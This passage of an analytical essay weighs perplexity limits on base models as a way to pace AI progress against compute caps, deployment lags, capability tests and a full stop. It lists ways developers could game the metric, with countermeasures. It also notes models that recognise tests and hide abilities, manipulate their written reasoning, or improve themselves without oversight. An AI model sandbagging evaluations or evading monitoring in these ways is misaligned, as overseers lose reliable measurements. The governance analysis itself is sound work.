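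The flat stretch on the chart after GPT-4 may hide some progress in pretraining. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and GPT-4o about 0.904, an improvement of only 0.006. If the new tokenizer cuts OpenAI's code into 3% fewer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for it, GPT-4o would have scored about 0.877 on the old scale, an improvement of 0.033. Pachocki's list of abilities would then also mix two scales, since the values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would be about 1.02 and 0.94 in the newer tokens.

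Anthropic changed tokenizers too. Its newest tokenizer splits Playcode's TypeScript file into 31% more tokens than its previous one, which by itself would lower a score per token by 24%. But Anthropic's scores fell by only 19% between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and the unreleased model of November 2026. If Anthropic had not corrected for the change, its newest model would be about 6% worse at predicting code than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is hard to believe. Unless Anthropic's code is very unlike Playcode's file, the company has probably corrected its figures or uses a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer.

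*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each laboratory also uses its own units. With the token counts from Playcode's file, GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.761 converts to about 0.18 nats per character. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 0.237 would convert to about 0.10 if Anthropic measured in nats per token, but to about 0.16 if it measured in bits per character. Depending on the unit, Anthropic's model could therefore appear to have slightly more than half the loss of OpenAI's, or only slightly less loss. Even after conversion to the same unit, the scores would come from tests on different code.

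Comparing percentage reductions avoids the problem of units, as long as each company keeps its unit the same over time. OpenAI reduced its log-perplexity by 19% from GPT-4o to its unreleased model of November 2026, which 机器之心 puts at 0.732. Anthropic achieved the same reduction from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out at about the same time as GPT-4o, to its unreleased November model. Laboratories could define a limit as a percentage below an earlier model's score. But equal percentages would not necessarily mean equal progress, because some code is inherently less predictable and leaves less room for improvement.

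### What a better unit does not repair

A model's loss per character still depends on the test text. Repetitive configuration files are easier to predict than experimental research code, so OpenAI and Anthropic could report different losses for the same model if they tested it on different repositories.

In *PALOMA*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) criticize reporting perplexity on one undivided body of held-out text, because such text contains many domains, or kinds of language, and a model's score in one domain need not carry over to another. Their benchmark tests models separately on 546 domains of English and code. Ivanov grouped nine collections of text into three mixes (code, web text and miscellaneous) and found that scores on the mixes correlated strongly. Scores on individual collections also correlated, but not always as strongly. A single company's repository is more like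 one of these collections than like a mix, so a common limit would be safer if it were measured on a broad mix of texts.

Another problem is contamination, which happens when the test text gets into the training data and makes the model's score look too good. Under a limit this would hurt the developer, because the model would seem nearer the threshold than it is. Ivanov avoided contamination by using only text written after the developers finished collecting training data. A permanent limit would need new text of this kind every year or so, and the new text might be easier or harder to predict than the old. Whoever ran the test could correct for that by scoring a few older models on both sets of text.

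Toby Ord's concern about the share of code in the training data also applies to comparisons between laboratories, since a company that trains mostly on code will probably beat an equally capable rival on a test made of code. A formula can correct for differences in the number of tokens, but not for this, because it is a real difference between the models. If the test included many kinds of text, the laboratories would at least have to decide openly how much each kind should count.

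O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, rejects a threshold partly because models of identical capacity can score differently depending on the tokenizer's design, the size of its vocabulary and the distribution of the test data. Scoring per character rather than per token addresses the first two problems. Differences in test data are still a good reason not to compare today's published scores, but laboratories could greatly reduce this problem by agreeing on a common test.

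### The replies from OpenAI

Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, answered the tokenizer objection on 22 November. According to Manheim's summary of their posts, they said that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. For the tokenizer, the arithmetic supports this. Manheim himself accepted that Pachocki's wording, "perplexity and other measurements", allows an adjustment.

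Manheim was not satisfied, because "good faith efforts to reach a common rule" should not leave the other side to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. He has a point. Pachocki wanted a metric "to compare between model developers" and admits in his essay that scores are hard to compare, yet he gives the window for new abilities in OpenAI's own tokens. OpenAI could have added the loss per byte to its chart. A rival that had to ask for a correction might seem to want a more lenient limit, even if it only wanted the same one.

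But this was a fault of presentation more than evidence of bad faith. Pachocki did not propose 0.68 as a limit, so he was not asking Anthropic to accept an unfair one. A company naturally reports its data in the unit it has used for years, as Anthropic did two weeks later.

### How a developer could raise its score

Developers usually want their models to look better on tests than they are. A limit on perplexity would reverse this incentive, because it forbids low values and a developer close to the limit would want a higher score. A small increase might be enough. If the limit were 0.68, raising a model's score from 0.67 to 0.69 would take an increase of only 3%.

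In a comment under Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it must be easy to "increase perplexity but only trivially hurt capabilities you care about". Manheim replied that a base model's perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible metrics, though he agreed that a developer could easily game it by sabotaging the model on a particular dataset.

Ivanov's extreme example of such sabotage is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any token that contains one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, although the model could be as capable as any other. Ivanov suspects that laboratories could get away with "less stupid things in this spirit".

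A developer could easily construct a milder version by making the model give certain rare tokens a probability of about two in a billion. Each appearance of one of these tokens in the test would add 20 nats to the model's total loss. If one token in a thousand were of this kind, the average loss would rise by about 0.02, enough to move the model from 0.67 to 0.69. Later training could make the tokens usable again.

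The developer could also make the model less confident in all its predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on confidence. For example, a model choosing between two tokens might pick the right one nine times out of ten. Its average loss is 0.325 if it gives each choice a probability of 0.9, but 0.441, or 36% higher, if it gives the same choices a probability of 0.7. Its accuracy is the same in both cases.

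A per-token limit would allow a developer to raise its model's score without changing how well the model predicts text. A tokenizer that split the test text into 10% fewer tokens would raise a score of 0.66 to 0.73. The developer might have good commercial reasons for the change, since a model that processes fewer tokens is cheaper to run.

Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports them, are harder to call cheating because they belong to ordinary training. One concerns the learning rate, which sets how much a model is adjusted at each training step. Many developers reduce it towards the end of training, which lowers the model's loss. A developer could reduce it differently, so that the base model scored worse, and make up the difference during post-training. Raschka has compared three pretraining recipes that handle the learning rate differently, so an unusual schedule would not prove anything about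 a company's motives.

A developer could also train a base model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token, or use text diffusion, in which a model refines many tokens at once instead of writing them one after another. It could let the format of the test files become less like that of the training data, or move some ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, after the official measurement. Kaplan argues that even developers who don't set out to cheat will tend to prefer methods that give a higher score if a limit makes a low one a disadvantage. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

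Kaplan thinks capability tests are harder to game in this direction. Customers notice when a finished model gets worse, so a company would have to damage its own product or lie about the results, and an audit could expose the lie more easily. This is a good argument for limits based on finished models, but it is weaker for models used only internally, because a company could deliberately score badly on an official test and still use the model's full capabilities in its own research.

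One argument for Manheim's view is that a company that games its perplexity also needs to know the true value. As Kaplan notes, researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be. A laboratory that sabotaged its official score would probably keep an accurate one for its researchers, and an auditor or a whistleblower could find it. The trick with the learning rate would leave less evidence, because the worse score would be the base model's real one.

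Stein-Perlman seems right about a limit that laboratories check for themselves. Faisal reports that Kaplan thinks a model's loss usually gives a lower bound on its ability but not an upper bound. A model cannot get a very low score on unfamiliar text by accident, so a low score is good evidence of ability. A high score may come from a weak model or from a strong one that its developer has made to look weak. Under a limit on perplexity, however, a high score lets the developer continue.

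### What a verifier would need

The Rupture Brief points out that, so far, each laboratory scores itself on its own code. An outside verifier would first need a test text that the developers had not seen. Secrecy would mainly keep them from sabotaging the model on that text, the kind of gaming Manheim considers easy, rather than from training on it, as with an ordinary benchmark. The verifier would also have to keep the company from recording the text during the test, or use each text only once.

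The verifier would need the base model itself and the training records to confirm that the company's finished model was built from the base model it had submitted. Access to the public chatbot would not be enough, because post-training changes the probabilities that a model gives to ordinary text, and companies don't usually show customers the full set of probabilities.

The laboratories would then have to agree on how to calculate the score. Using loss per byte would correct for differences between their tokenizers, but they would also have to agree on how much earlier text a model is given before each prediction. A model given 50 pages of a program will usually predict the next line better than one given only the previous few lines.

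With this access, a verifier could counter many of the known tricks:

| Way to raise the score | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Use a tokenizer that makes fewer tokens | Score by the byte |
| Give certain tokens almost no probability | Look for a few tokens with enormous losses |
| Make the model less confident throughout | Rescale its probabilities and keep the best score |
| Finish pretraining with an unfavorable learning rate | Train a copy briefly at a falling learning rate and test it again |
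| Let the format of the test drift from the training data | Test the same text in several formats |
| Move next-token prediction into a later stage | Test copies from later stages too, and count the lowest score |
| Switch to text diffusion | Use a different measure |

A verifier could rescale the probabilities in an afternoon at little expense. Training a copy of a frontier model further would be much more expensive, and the company would have to let outsiders alter its most valuable product, or at least alter it under their supervision. The test might also cause disputes, because almost any model improves a little with more training. The laboratories would have to agree beforehand on how much improvement is suspicious.

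Evaluators inside the companies would most likely do this work, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to admit them. Kaplan also thinks scrutiny by regulators might deter gaming, according to The Rupture Brief. OpenAI has tracked its perplexity since at least 2019, so evaluators there could compare a suspicious result with years of internal records. They could report only whether a model had crossed the limit, which would reveal less to rivals than the curves OpenAI and Anthropic published.

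## Would a perplexity limit slow AI progress?

A perplexity limit would probably slow AI progress without stopping it. The only direct estimate so far, from a study of open-weight models, is that models held at a fixed perplexity would keep improving at about half the usual speed. The figure for OpenAI or Anthropic could be much higher or lower. Laboratories would also keep finding better training methods during the limit, and they could use them as soon as it ended.

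### What a limit on base models leaves out

The main objection is that limiting pretraining perplexity "wouldn't affect post-training", as Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in a comment under Davidmanheim's LessWrong post. Stein-Perlman asked whether OpenAI was suggesting that all post-training be allowed. Manheim agreed that a limit on pretraining alone is "fundamentally insufficient". Mowshowitz raised the same objection when he complained that perplexity misses at least half the picture, and it is also the first of Kaplan's three drawbacks.

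A developer whose base model was exactly at the perplexity limit could still give it more reinforcement learning, let it reason for longer before answering, and build it a better harness, the software that connects a model to tools and files. Raschka points out that a model needs a harness to apply its knowledge to a task.

The objection is older than Pachocki's proposal. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were writing AI laws on the assumption that more capable models would come from larger-scale pretraining. Companies were already turning to reasoning at the time of use instead. Caputo also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". OpenAI's scores for 2026 contradict this, but the objection only requires that a second route to better models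 exists, not that pretraining has stalled.

The second route has been very productive, according to Anthropic's figures. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same log-perplexity, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI released the two models about eleven months apart, so the gain was 24 points a year. Faisal lists a similar climb at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses and score 130, 133 and 140. This 10-point rise took about eight months, or roughly 15 points a year. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, puts the usual rise in the best score at 16.6 points a year. A limit set in mid-2024 at the two companies' perplexity at the time would hardly have slowed them over the following months.

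Those months were unusual because reasoning models arrived then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of these models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. It is hard to say which change contributed most to the acceleration. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, within a few months laboratories began using more computing power to run their models, did more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning.

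One of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, an index based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no speed-up. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If that is the reason, post-training most improves the abilities that developers target, and a perplexity limit would hold back general ability more than one would expect from scores on popular benchmarks.

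### What the "other measurements" would have to cover

Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the objection does not defeat his proposal as he wrote it. But it does mean that the limits would have to rely largely on the other measurements, which he did not name.

At a minimum, they would have to measure what a model can do after post-training, with a good harness and plenty of time to reason. Reasoning time matters because the same model can score very differently depending on how long it reasons. In OpenAI's published charts for o1, its first reasoning model, a hundredfold increase in computing power per answer could raise a score from about 20% to 80%. A laboratory that tested its model with little reasoning could stay below a capability limit, then sell or internally use a version that reasons for much longer. The agreement would have to fix the amount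 of reasoning or require testing at the largest amount anyone intends to use.

The measurements would also need to cover AI research. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A model doesn't need a record-low perplexity to speed up research if post-training has made it a good programmer. Lorica thinks the share of development work done by AI and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

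A perplexity limit could still be useful alongside a limit on finished models. Perplexity can be measured earlier, and it gives some warning of reasoning that a model does not write out, which a benchmark score would not reveal.

### Ivanov's estimate

On 30 November, Vladimir Ivanov of the research group Aether published the first attempt to quantify the objection by estimating how fast models improve even if perplexity stays the same.

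Ivanov used every open-weight reasoning model that had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on the machine. The 19 remaining models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

The study uses the index to measure capability. Epoch AI jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability from the results, which puts models on a common scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. A plain average of scores would be misleading because benchmarks differ in difficulty and no model is tested on all of them. The units are arbitrary, as in an IQ test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4.

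Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of each base model, corrected it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula:

capability score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The number b is how much a better base model raises the score of the finished model, and c is how many points a year models gained for other reasons. Two models with the same log-perplexity, released a year apart, should differ by c points on average. Ivanov estimates c at 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.90).

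To estimate the usual speed, Ivanov applied Epoch AI's method to the best open-weight models of the reasoning era and found a rise of 13.3 points a year (90% interval: 11.6 to 14.9). Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52% (95% interval: 35% to 75%).

Over two years, the best open-weight models would ordinarily gain 26.6 points, compared with 13.8 if base models were held at a fixed perplexity. The table also shows the result at each end of Ivanov's interval.

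| Speed under a limit | Gain in two years | Time needed to gain 26.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 35% of usual | 9.3 points | 5.7 years |
| 52% of usual | 13.8 points | 3.9 years |
| 75% of usual | 20.0 points | 2.7 years |
| No limit | 26.6 points | 2 years |

These figures are for a developer already at the limit. A developer that had not yet reached it would continue at full speed until it did.

The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or the miscellaneous mix. Other changes to the method, such as using models from only one laboratory, affected the result more, but 52% stayed within the margin of error each time.

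### Does "at most halve" follow?

Ivanov concludes that, if the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit on base-model perplexity "can at most halve the speed of AI progress". Halving is presumably the upper bound because the 19 models gained 6.9 points a year at fixed perplexity while their developers were also free to spend money and talent on better base models. Under a limit, developers would have less reason to improve base models and could put the same resources into post-training. Any gaming of the metric would weaken the limit further.

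"At most" is still too strong for the evidence. One half is the central estimate, but the lower end of the interval is 35%, which would mean that a limit removed almost two-thirds of the usual speed. The argument about shifting resources is a reason to expect a slowdown smaller than one half.

How much smaller depends on what the shifted resources could achieve. Suppose a laboratory divides its training computation equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Moving the pretraining half to reinforcement learning would double the computation used there, but the laboratory could do this only once. On OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a doubling would add about five percentage points. Researchers who moved from pretraining might contribute more than the computing power,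 because they could find better methods instead of running the old ones for longer.

Work on pretraining would also remain useful. Faisal reports Kaplan's concern that a limit could push laboratories towards smaller base models with more post-training. A developer that learned to reach the permitted perplexity with a smaller model would need less compute to run it. This would leave more compute for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, both of which require running the model many times.

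Post-training could also slow down by itself. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, written before GPT-6 existed, points out that the computing power for reasoning training had been growing much faster than that for pretraining. This is feasible while reasoning training uses little computing power, but once it makes up most of the total, tripling it means nearly tripling the total. Epoch AI thought the pace could not last much more than a year. Ivanov's models come from roughly this period of rapid growth, so post-training may later deliver less than 6.9 points a year.

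The leading companies' capability scores show no sign of such a slowdown. nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of progress each doubled once and have since stayed roughly constant. But OpenAI's base models began to improve rapidly in 2026, which may have offset slower gains elsewhere.

That possibility exposes a weakness in the formula, which adds the same number of points every year for everything other than perplexity. If those other gains had continued at the same rate when OpenAI's log-perplexity began to fall steeply, the company's capability scores should have begun to rise noticeably faster too, but they did not. If METR is right that the balance between better base models and better use of long outputs has changed over time, the share of progress that a limit would remove has also changed. A limit would have removed very little at OpenAI in 2025 and might remove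 more than half today.

The study's formula has to separate the effects of perplexity and post-training, which usually improve together in newer models. An R² of 0.90 doesn't show that it separated them correctly, because a formula can predict scores well and still attribute too much to one cause. The wide range of model sizes helps, since a small model from 2026 can have the same perplexity as a much larger one from 2025. But the study covers only 19 models, and several come from the same developer and share methods, so they provide less evidence than the same number from separate developers.

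The comparison with the usual speed is also imperfect, because the 6.9-point figure is the average improvement across all 19 models, including small ones, while the 13.3-point figure tracks only the best model at each moment. If small models have been catching up with large ones, 6.9 points overestimates what the best models would gain under a limit.

Open-weight developers can learn from stronger closed models too, for example by training on their answers. Some of the improvement at fixed perplexity may therefore come from other companies' better base models. A limit that stopped OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from improving their base models would gradually cut off that source, which the leading companies never had to the same degree. This would make the real slowdown larger than one half.

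Ivanov calls it "far from given" that the result transfers to closed models, and is especially unsure whether it would hold if post-training and longer reasoning were the only ways left to improve models, a situation nobody has observed. OpenAI and Anthropic could make a better estimate because they already have perplexity and capability scores for many unreleased models.

### Better methods would accumulate

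Stein-Perlman also objects that a limit on models would not limit research, even if it covered post-training. Laboratories would "keep accumulating algorithmic progress" while the limit held, and they could put all of it into the first model they trained afterwards. Anthropic has the same worry.

A rough calculation shows how large a jump could follow the end of a limit. Suppose OpenAI stopped at a log-perplexity of 0.70 for a year, while its methods and computing power kept improving enough to lower log-perplexity by 0.156 a year, the 2026 rate that Cotra and Denain found. When the limit ended, OpenAI could in principle go straight to about 0.54. It would skip the whole range in which Pachocki expects new abilities, and nobody would have studied a model in between. The real jump would probably be smaller, because researchers could test new methods only on models within the limit. Some methods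 that work on small models fail on large ones, and OpenAI could not find out which until it could train a large one.

If gw is right that OpenAI's steep improvement in 2026 came from applying a two-year backlog of research, something like this has already happened, though no agreement had held that research back.

The backlog also makes Ivanov's estimate of half speed less useful for predicting long-run progress, because the estimate applies only while a limit holds. A laboratory that catches up afterwards will have lost much less than half of the progress. As an extreme example, the AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week delay from Anthropic's pause in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

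The successive limits in Pachocki's plan are a partial answer. If the second limit were 0.67, a laboratory that met the first milestone could go from 0.70 to 0.67 but would then have to stop again, however good its methods had become. The backlog would let it reach the second limit quickly, perhaps on its first attempt. From then on, the pace of progress would depend almost entirely on how fast the laboratories met their safety milestones.

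That answer fails if the laboratories abandon the scheme. Stein-Perlman thinks they would probably do so suddenly if China stole their methods. A training method can fit into a few pages of notes or code, so it is easier to steal than a large model, though the thief would still need enough computing power to use it. A limit would at least ensure that no model beyond the threshold existed for anyone to steal, but the American companies would drop it when their backlog was largest and a competitor had the same one. Stein-Perlman therefore thinks pacing has to restrain AI research as well as the models it produces.

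### Is half the speed worth having?

Ivanov does not think the result counts against the proposal, since halving the rate of progress "is better than doing nothing" and might even be the right amount of slowdown. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects a perplexity limit because post-training would continue. If a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring takes two years to develop, it matters a good deal whether models gain 14 or 27 points in that time.

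Pachocki's limit would also change the kind of progress AI makes. He wants to hold back base models because better ones can do more reasoning without writing it down. Under his limit, more of the remaining gains would come from written reasoning, which people and monitors have some chance of reading. Progress at half speed might therefore be more than twice as easy to supervise. But more reinforcement learning could make the written reasoning less trustworthy. Kaplan warns about badly designed rewards, and Pachocki himself observes that models are getting better at manipulating what they write down.

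The benefit also depends on the laboratories using the time well. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. A limit with no achievable milestone would have to stay in place for many years while models kept improving. At 6.9 points a year, they would gain 69 points in a decade without crossing the limit, if the trend lasted that long. For comparison, 56 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the strongest model Anthropic had in November 2026, more than two years later.

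## What did critics propose instead?

Most of the alternatives would restrict AI research, or the use of AI in it, rather than how well base models predict text. In a 22 November comment on David Manheim's LessWrong post, Zach Stein-Perlman called restrictions on creating models that are too capable "a fundamentally bad way to do pacing". Stein-Perlman would prefer to cap the computing power that laboratories spend on making AI more capable or, as a second choice, to make them wait before using a new model in their own research. Anthropic would test what finished models can do. Manheim would stop all training until developers have agreed on rules.

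| Proposal | What it limits | What an outsider would have to check | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | How well base models predict text | The base model's score | When monitoring reaches a milestone |
| Compute cap | The share of computing power spent on making AI more capable | Records of all the work on the company's chips | When a more lasting policy replaces it |
| Deployment lag | Which models a company uses for AI research | Which models its researchers and AI agents use | After a fixed time for each model |
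| Capability evaluations | Models that pass a danger threshold | Results of tests on finished models | When safeguards match the ability |
| Full stop | All training | That no chips are training a model | When developers agree on rules |

### Compute caps

Stein-Perlman favors *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a plan published five days before Pachocki's essay. Under the plan, a company would log every job on its chips, including who started it and which model and data it used. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable. The company would publish the share of computing power that went to each purpose, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects not classed as making AI more capable, so readers could judge the sorting.

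A job counts as capabilities work if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. Without this rule, a company could label much of its ordinary research as safety work. But the rule would put some useful safety work under the cap. A method that stopped models from exploiting badly designed rewards, for example, might also make them better at their tasks.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the effect with an invented company:

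| Use of computing power | No cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers would get 2.7 times as much computing power as before, so the company could earn money from much of what it no longer used for research.

In the copy of the plan on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want to use it to put a more durable policy in place.

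The delay is limited partly because the cap applies to a share of a company's computing power. A company that cut capabilities work from 66% to 20% would need 3.3 times as much computing power to do as much of that work as before. If its computing power tripled every year, it would get there in about 13 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete. By that logic, a single cut would set a company back but not slow it permanently. However, the model assumes that software cannot improve explosively without more chips, and many supporters of caps fear that it can.

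Some of the freed computing power would go to safety research, and one economic model suggests that this matters more than the cut. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In the model, giving safety research a large amount of computing power early on, all of it from customers, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. But the model sets a deadline for every new capability, so it cannot show what a long slowdown would achieve, and it is a better argument for giving safety research more computing power than against caps.

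A cap would be much harder to audit than a perplexity score. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, though they think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%. They worry most that a company might run capabilities work on someone else's chips or put it in the wrong category, even without meaning to deceive anyone.

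Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every form of pacing needs verified records of how companies use their compute, because a company can use chips that auditors do not monitor to break almost any rule. A laboratory could evade a perplexity limit in this way by submitting one base model for testing and training a better one elsewhere.

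### Is perplexity a better measure than computing power?

Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, prefers perplexity to computing power alone because laboratories are getting more out of the same chips. If a law limits each training run to a fixed number of operations and a laboratory finds a way to get the same result from half as many, it can legally train a model that would previously have broken the limit. A regulator would miss this by counting operations but would notice it by measuring perplexity, because the base model's score would be lower.

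Epoch AI gives three more reasons why training computation is a poor guide to what a model can do. Reasoning training often adds more ability per operation than other post-training. Developers also spend computing power on methods that a count of training operations can leave out, such as distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. A finished model's abilities also depend heavily on its tools. But perplexity doesn't measure the gains from reasoning training and tools either, so these points support testing finished models more than Pachocki's metric.

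Tenobrus's argument is strong against a limit on the size of a training run, but weaker against Dean and Larsen's cap, which also covers the experiments researchers need to find more efficient methods. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) provides some support for limiting those experiments. METR had attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers produce more ideas with AI will also buy more computing power to test them, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half.

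Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities work keeps about 30% of its computing power. If labor stayed the same, software progress would continue at 0.30^0.45, or about 58%, of its previous speed. AI agents need chips too, so labor would probably fall. If it also fell to 30%, progress would fall to 30%. A cap could therefore slow research at least about as much as Ivanov thinks a perplexity limit would slow models, and it would leave less of a backlog.

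There is also evidence that good ideas don't always need many chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computation went into developing 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would slow such innovation much, although the compute needed for innovations that used significant resources doubled every year. Even 15% of a leading laboratory's chips would be enough to test many small ideas. The cap would have more effect on ideas that researchers can only test at large scale.

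### Deployment lags

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026), describes limits on which models a company may use for AI research. Under a three-month deployment lag, a company could only use models that were at least three months old, or newer ones that were no more capable than those. A freeze would bar any model above a chosen level of capability from working on AI research.

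A wait slows AI-driven research because the company has to keep working with its older, slower model. Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, so the company could finish the next model in four months. Using the old model for the first two months would extend that to about 4.7 months. If the new model instead tripled the speed of research, the same wait would extend a four-month project to 5.3 months. A wait therefore causes a longer delay as AI contributes more to research, although it can never delay a single model by more than the length of the wait.

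The 60-to-90-day waiting period in Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, and a government agency could extend it substantially. In a passage quoted in Lifland's reply, Amodei regards it as unremarkable that companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. The waiting period is meant to separate these cases. In another passage, reproduced in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), Amodei argues that even a short wait gives people more time to study a model before it can improve the next one.

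Reece, a blogger, observes that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman focus on how much smarter than people it should become. Lags and perplexity limits differ in a similar way. With only a lag, models could keep becoming more capable indefinitely, while a perplexity limit alone wouldn't restrict how fast a laboratory reached the threshold.

To check a lag, an auditor would have to know which model every internal job was running. Lifland's essay on compute disclosures lists further loopholes. A company could release a new model to the public, have the public version do AI research and use the results internally. It could also use a competitor's newest model. Requiring the same delay before public release would help close these loopholes, but the company would lose sales while it waited.

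Lifland and Dean consider compute caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and say they may change their minds. Dean helped write the cap proposal, so such a weak preference for caps counts in favor of lags. Political feasibility aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag or freeze has more lasting benefits. If one were much easier to get adopted, they would push for that one.

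### Capability evaluations

Anthropic prefers capability evaluations, and Amodei's proposed law depends heavily on testing by government agencies or outside organizations they license. Companies would also have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally.

Tests measure the finished model, including what post-training and tools add, and their results are easier to interpret than a perplexity score. They would also be less likely to hold back a harmless model just because it predicts text unusually well.

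One objection is that models eventually solve nearly every task in a test, so it stops distinguishing between them. This matters less for enforcing a limit than for tracking progress over the long term. To enforce a threshold, a test only has to separate models below it from models above it, even if all later models get full marks. The next threshold will need a new, harder test, though, and somebody has to design it before knowing which abilities will appear.

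The other objection is harder to answer. Pachocki's essay predicts "further increases in evaluation and training awareness", meaning that models will more often recognize when they are being tested or trained. A model that recognizes a test could hide an ability or behave better than usual. A developer can still manipulate a perplexity score, but the model has less opportunity to, because the evaluator reads the probabilities the base model gives to existing text and doesn't have to ask it to attempt a dangerous task.

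The AI Futures Project objects to any reliance on thresholds of this kind. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Pachocki's perplexity limit has the same weakness unless the laboratories set the first threshold well before the danger.

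### A full stop

Manheim replied to Stein-Perlman that, because so much is unknown and so much is at stake, developers should begin with "a full stop of all training" and resume only once they have settled the rules. This would include post-training, so developers could not use more reinforcement learning to compensate for less pretraining. The rule is also easy to state, since any training run would break it. But auditors would still have to find out whether a company was training a model on undeclared chips.

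Manheim's stop would end when the developers agreed, even if no one had shown that it was safe to continue. Companies losing money during the stop would have equally strong reasons to negotiate quickly and to accept weak rules.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also wants AI developers to stop. He compares them to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first read Amodei as offering to slow to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after seeing Anthropic's 14-day wait. He assumes there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the dangerous stage, which he considers optimistic. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days.

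Amodei opposes a stop because authoritarian states might then build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position. He prefers to adjust the speed of progress to what institutions can handle, but complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice, a problem that Manheim's plan at least avoids.

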